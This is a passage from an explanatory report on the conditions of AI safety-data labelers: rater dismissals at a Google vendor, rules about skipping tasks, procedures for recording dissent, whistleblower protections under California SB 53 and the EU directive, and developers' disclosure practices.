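Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes DeepMind's rules for research projects that pay people to label data. Researchers must, without exception, give workers a way to reach them with questions and concerns. They may not reject large batches of work without a reason, and they must pay for workers' time unless there is clear evidence of fraud.

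These rules would have helped the worker in India, but they would help less with the paracetamol question if the complaint went to the researcher who had written the disputed rule and wanted to keep it.

### Dismissals among Google's raters

In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against GlobalLogic, the vendor that supplies many of Google's raters. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports that GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who rated, labeled and trained Google's AI products. The union alleged that the company banned workers from discussing wages in its internal social channels and fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, for starting those discussions. Levario had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. In a recording the union shared, a manager encourages staff to "share memes"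 but not content that "feels negative".

Google replied that the raters work for Hitachi, GlobalLogic's owner, which is responsible for their employment conditions. It added that it audits whether suppliers follow its code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment.

WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products had lost their jobs. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), the contractors said they were dismissed without warning in August, and workers alleged that the dismissals were part of a broader effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that two raters complained of unfair dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organize. Levario said his dismissal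 followed a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi.

These are allegations, and vendors also lay raters off when a client needs fewer of them. The dispute was about pay and conditions, so it isn't evidence that anyone lost a job for objecting to a safety label. But raters who believe a colleague was fired over a survey will probably hesitate to criticize the client's guideline. And if only the vendor is responsible for how it treats raters, as Google answered, nobody at Google has to protect raters who object to the labels it wants.

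US law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, even if they have no union. But a complaint that a labeling rule endangers users may not count as a complaint about working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate a fired employee with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages.

Labelers have also begun to organize in Kenya. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) profiles the Data Labelers Association, which held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026 to sign up members. The association wants better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In December, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported on Data Workers United, a new initiative that aims to connect such groups worldwide.

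An association of labelers could pass on an objection from several members without naming them, if their confidentiality agreements allowed it. The association would also be bargaining over pay, so a developer should check its claims about labels just as it would check a vendor's.

### A paid "cannot judge"

Labelers sometimes need to say only that they don't know. The instructions for Google's raters once told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or math. In December 2024 TechCrunch revealed that GlobalLogic had received new instructions, which Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." The new instructions told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the domain knowledge. Raters could still skip a task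 if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

Google said raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters were judging only what they understood. That is reasonable if the form scores each quality separately and lets raters leave some blank, since someone who knows nothing about medicines can still tell whether an answer is readable. But a rater can't complete only part of a single safety label, and the rater's note is useless if the people training the filter never see it.

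A labeling form should include a "cannot judge" answer that pays the same as any other. The labeler picks a reason, which determines where the item goes next. For example, a pharmacist gets the questions that need medical knowledge, and the guideline's writers get those where its wording is unclear. Someone who finds an item too distressing can pass it on without explaining further.

If "cannot judge" answers count as errors, labelers will guess instead. If they don't count at all and the vendor dismisses anyone who scores below 95%, even a labeler who is 90% sure has a reason to skip. A compromise is to give partial credit. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing and "cannot judge" earns 0.7, skipping raises a labeler's expected score only when they are less than 70% sure. The vendor can apply this scoring to reference items alone, since labelers don't know which ones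 those are.

Skipping costs money because another reader has to judge the skipped items. If 50 labelers each judge 200 items a day and skip 1%, that leaves 100 items. A pharmacist who charged $100 an hour and spent five minutes on each would cost about $830 a day, compared with $6,000 for the labelers' wages at $15 an hour. A vendor on a fixed fee would save that money by forbidding skips, so the developer should pay for second readings separately. The developer also shouldn't discard the skipped items, because if 40 of the 100 were dangerous, the filter would lose 40 difficult examples every day.

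### Recording an objection and answering it

The labeler who sees the user's earlier message can judge the paracetamol question perfectly well, so "cannot judge" is the wrong answer. What the labeler needs is a way to follow the rule and object to it at the same time. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. The labeler marks the item as the guideline requires and fills in a dissent field beside the label. The field records whether the labeler thinks someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule itself is wrong, with a sentence explaining why.
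2. The software stores everyone's first answer, any dissent, the final label and the guideline version. Nobody can overwrite the earlier entries, even after a meeting in which labelers have to agree.
3. Someone outside the product line decides the appeal. A reviewer from another line can handle a misapplied rule, but an objection to the rule itself goes to whoever signs off guideline changes.
4. The labeler gets a reasoned reply within two working days about a single label, or ten about a rule. If users may be in danger now, the reply is due the same day.
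5. An overdue objection goes to that person's superior. It doesn't succeed automatically, because then anyone could change the labels by filing more objections than the reviewer could read.
6. Each month, the developer counts how many objections it received, upheld, rejected and answered late.

In the first step, the labeler marks the paracetamol question "allow" and notes that the rule leaves out the earlier message. If some labelers marked it "block" on principle, the filter would learn from a mix of the official rule and their own, and the guideline's writers might never find out why.

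The monthly count should show which label the objectors wanted. Here is an imaginary quarter:

| What the labeler wanted | Objections | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Block" instead of "allow" | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| "Allow" instead of "block" | 80 | 48 | 60% |

The person deciding these appeals may favor "allow", or labelers may be too quick to ask for a "block". A blind recheck of both kinds of appeal can help show which is happening.

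If labelers file almost no objections, the rules may be good or the labelers may be afraid to object. To find out which, the developer can announce that a few of the guideline's practice examples each quarter will contain a deliberate mistake, then count how many draw an objection. If 20 labelers see a mistake and each has a 10% chance of objecting, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If eight out of ten mistakes draw no objection, labelers either aren't reading the examples or don't think objecting is worthwhile. The developer should correct the examples before anyone uses them for real work.

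Someone outside the vendor should also check what happens to labelers who object. Suppose 12 of the 40 who objected lost shifts in the next three months, compared with 26 of the 260 who didn't. Chance would produce a gap that large, 30% against 10%, less than one time in 100. The gap could also arise because objectors are weaker workers, so the vendor should be allowed to explain each case.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

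A labeler whose objection changes nothing may want to report the problem to a regulator. Legal protection for doing so depends largely on who employs the labeler and where.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some people who report dangers from the most powerful AI models. An earlier version also protected contractors, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The final law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

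The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that definition. California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees, though a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they count as one. A developer that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, and the employee can sue for damages.

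The range of protected subjects is just as narrow. Unless a developer has broken the law, SB 53 protects only reports of a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as expert help with a biological weapon. A filter that missed one overdose question a week would not qualify, no matter how many people died in separate incidents.

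The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers far more people. It protects the self-employed and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers", which includes a vendor's labelers. It forbids retaliation, including bad performance assessments and refusals to renew a temporary contract. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation. Confidentiality agreements cannot waive these rights.

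Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously, in any EU language, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

| Person | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee who manages the risk of critical incidents | Protected for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of law | Protected for reporting breaches of the EU laws it covers |
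| Developer's other employees | Protected for reporting violations of law | Same |
| Self-employed contractor | Generally not protected | Same |
| Vendor's employee | Not covered by SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks, but probably protected against the vendor for reporting violations of law | Same |
| Labeler in Kenya with a Kenyan contract | Not protected | Probably not protected |

The last row follows from the condition that EU law must govern the working relationship, so someone outside the EU needs an EU employment contract. Koivula and Koch explain this condition in their guide to the directive, and warn that some countries have written the directive into national law imperfectly and may be slow to add the AI Act.

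The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to give them an internal reporting channel, but lets each company decide whether to open that channel to a vendor's staff. Labelers can still report directly to the authorities. The larger problem is that the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the law's purpose, and a careless rule about paracetamol may not count as a breach.

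Protection for most objections to labeling rules will therefore depend on the developer's contracts. The developer can require vendors to let labelers report concerns to it, to outside reviewers and to regulators despite any confidentiality agreement. It can also borrow the EU's rule on proof by making a vendor that cuts a labeler's work within six months of an objection prove it had another reason. The EU's deadlines are less useful because they allow seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to give feedback, in which time 50 labelers could produce about 600,000 labels under the disputed rule.

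### What a developer should publish

Buyers, regulators and researchers can't judge a safety label without knowing the conditions under which someone made it. For the imaginary health feature, a developer could publish something like this with each major release:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Who paid | A vendor employed 50 labelers. The safety budget paid for them, and product staff could not end the contract |
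| How labelers were scored | Outside pharmacists wrote the reference answers, half of them harmless. Doubtful items did not affect pay |
| Time per item | The median was 40 seconds, and a tenth of items took over four minutes. Labelers earned their hourly rate throughout |
| Guideline changes | Four changes loosened the rules and two tightened them. Three of the four came in the month before launch |
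| Dissent | Labelers objected to 2% of "allow" labels and 0.5% of "block" labels. Reviewers upheld a third of objections and answered 4% late |

The fourth row is worth publishing because it would prompt an obvious question about the launch. The dissent rate needs more care. A vendor that wants to look good may discourage objections, so the share of deliberately planted mistakes that labelers caught should appear beside the rate. Small teams should combine their figures with those of other teams, or readers inside the company could work out who objected.

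Publishing the guideline itself could help people evade the safeguard. If users learned that labelers judge only the latest message, some would put the alarming part of a request in an earlier one. Determined users may find that gap by trial and error anyway, but publishing the guideline would make it easier to find. The developer can publish the date, direction, reason and measured effect of each change and show the exact wording only to outside reviewers.

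SB 53 has a sensible rule for similar cases. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons permit, and keep the full version for five years. For labeling, someone outside the product team should decide what to redact. This doesn't justify hiding how labelers were paid or how often they objected, since neither fact helps anyone get past a filter.

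Disclosure can also make a conflict of interest worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra inflation.

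A developer may not feel the same license to exaggerate as an adviser with a jar of coins, but its readers, like the guessers, won't know how much to discount what they are told. Someone who learns that the product team paid the labelers still doesn't know whether to distrust one label in a hundred or one in five. The developer should therefore publish its back-check results alongside the labelers' interests. For example, a hospital choosing a chatbot can act on a finding that labelers wrongly allowed 12% of doubtful dose questions.
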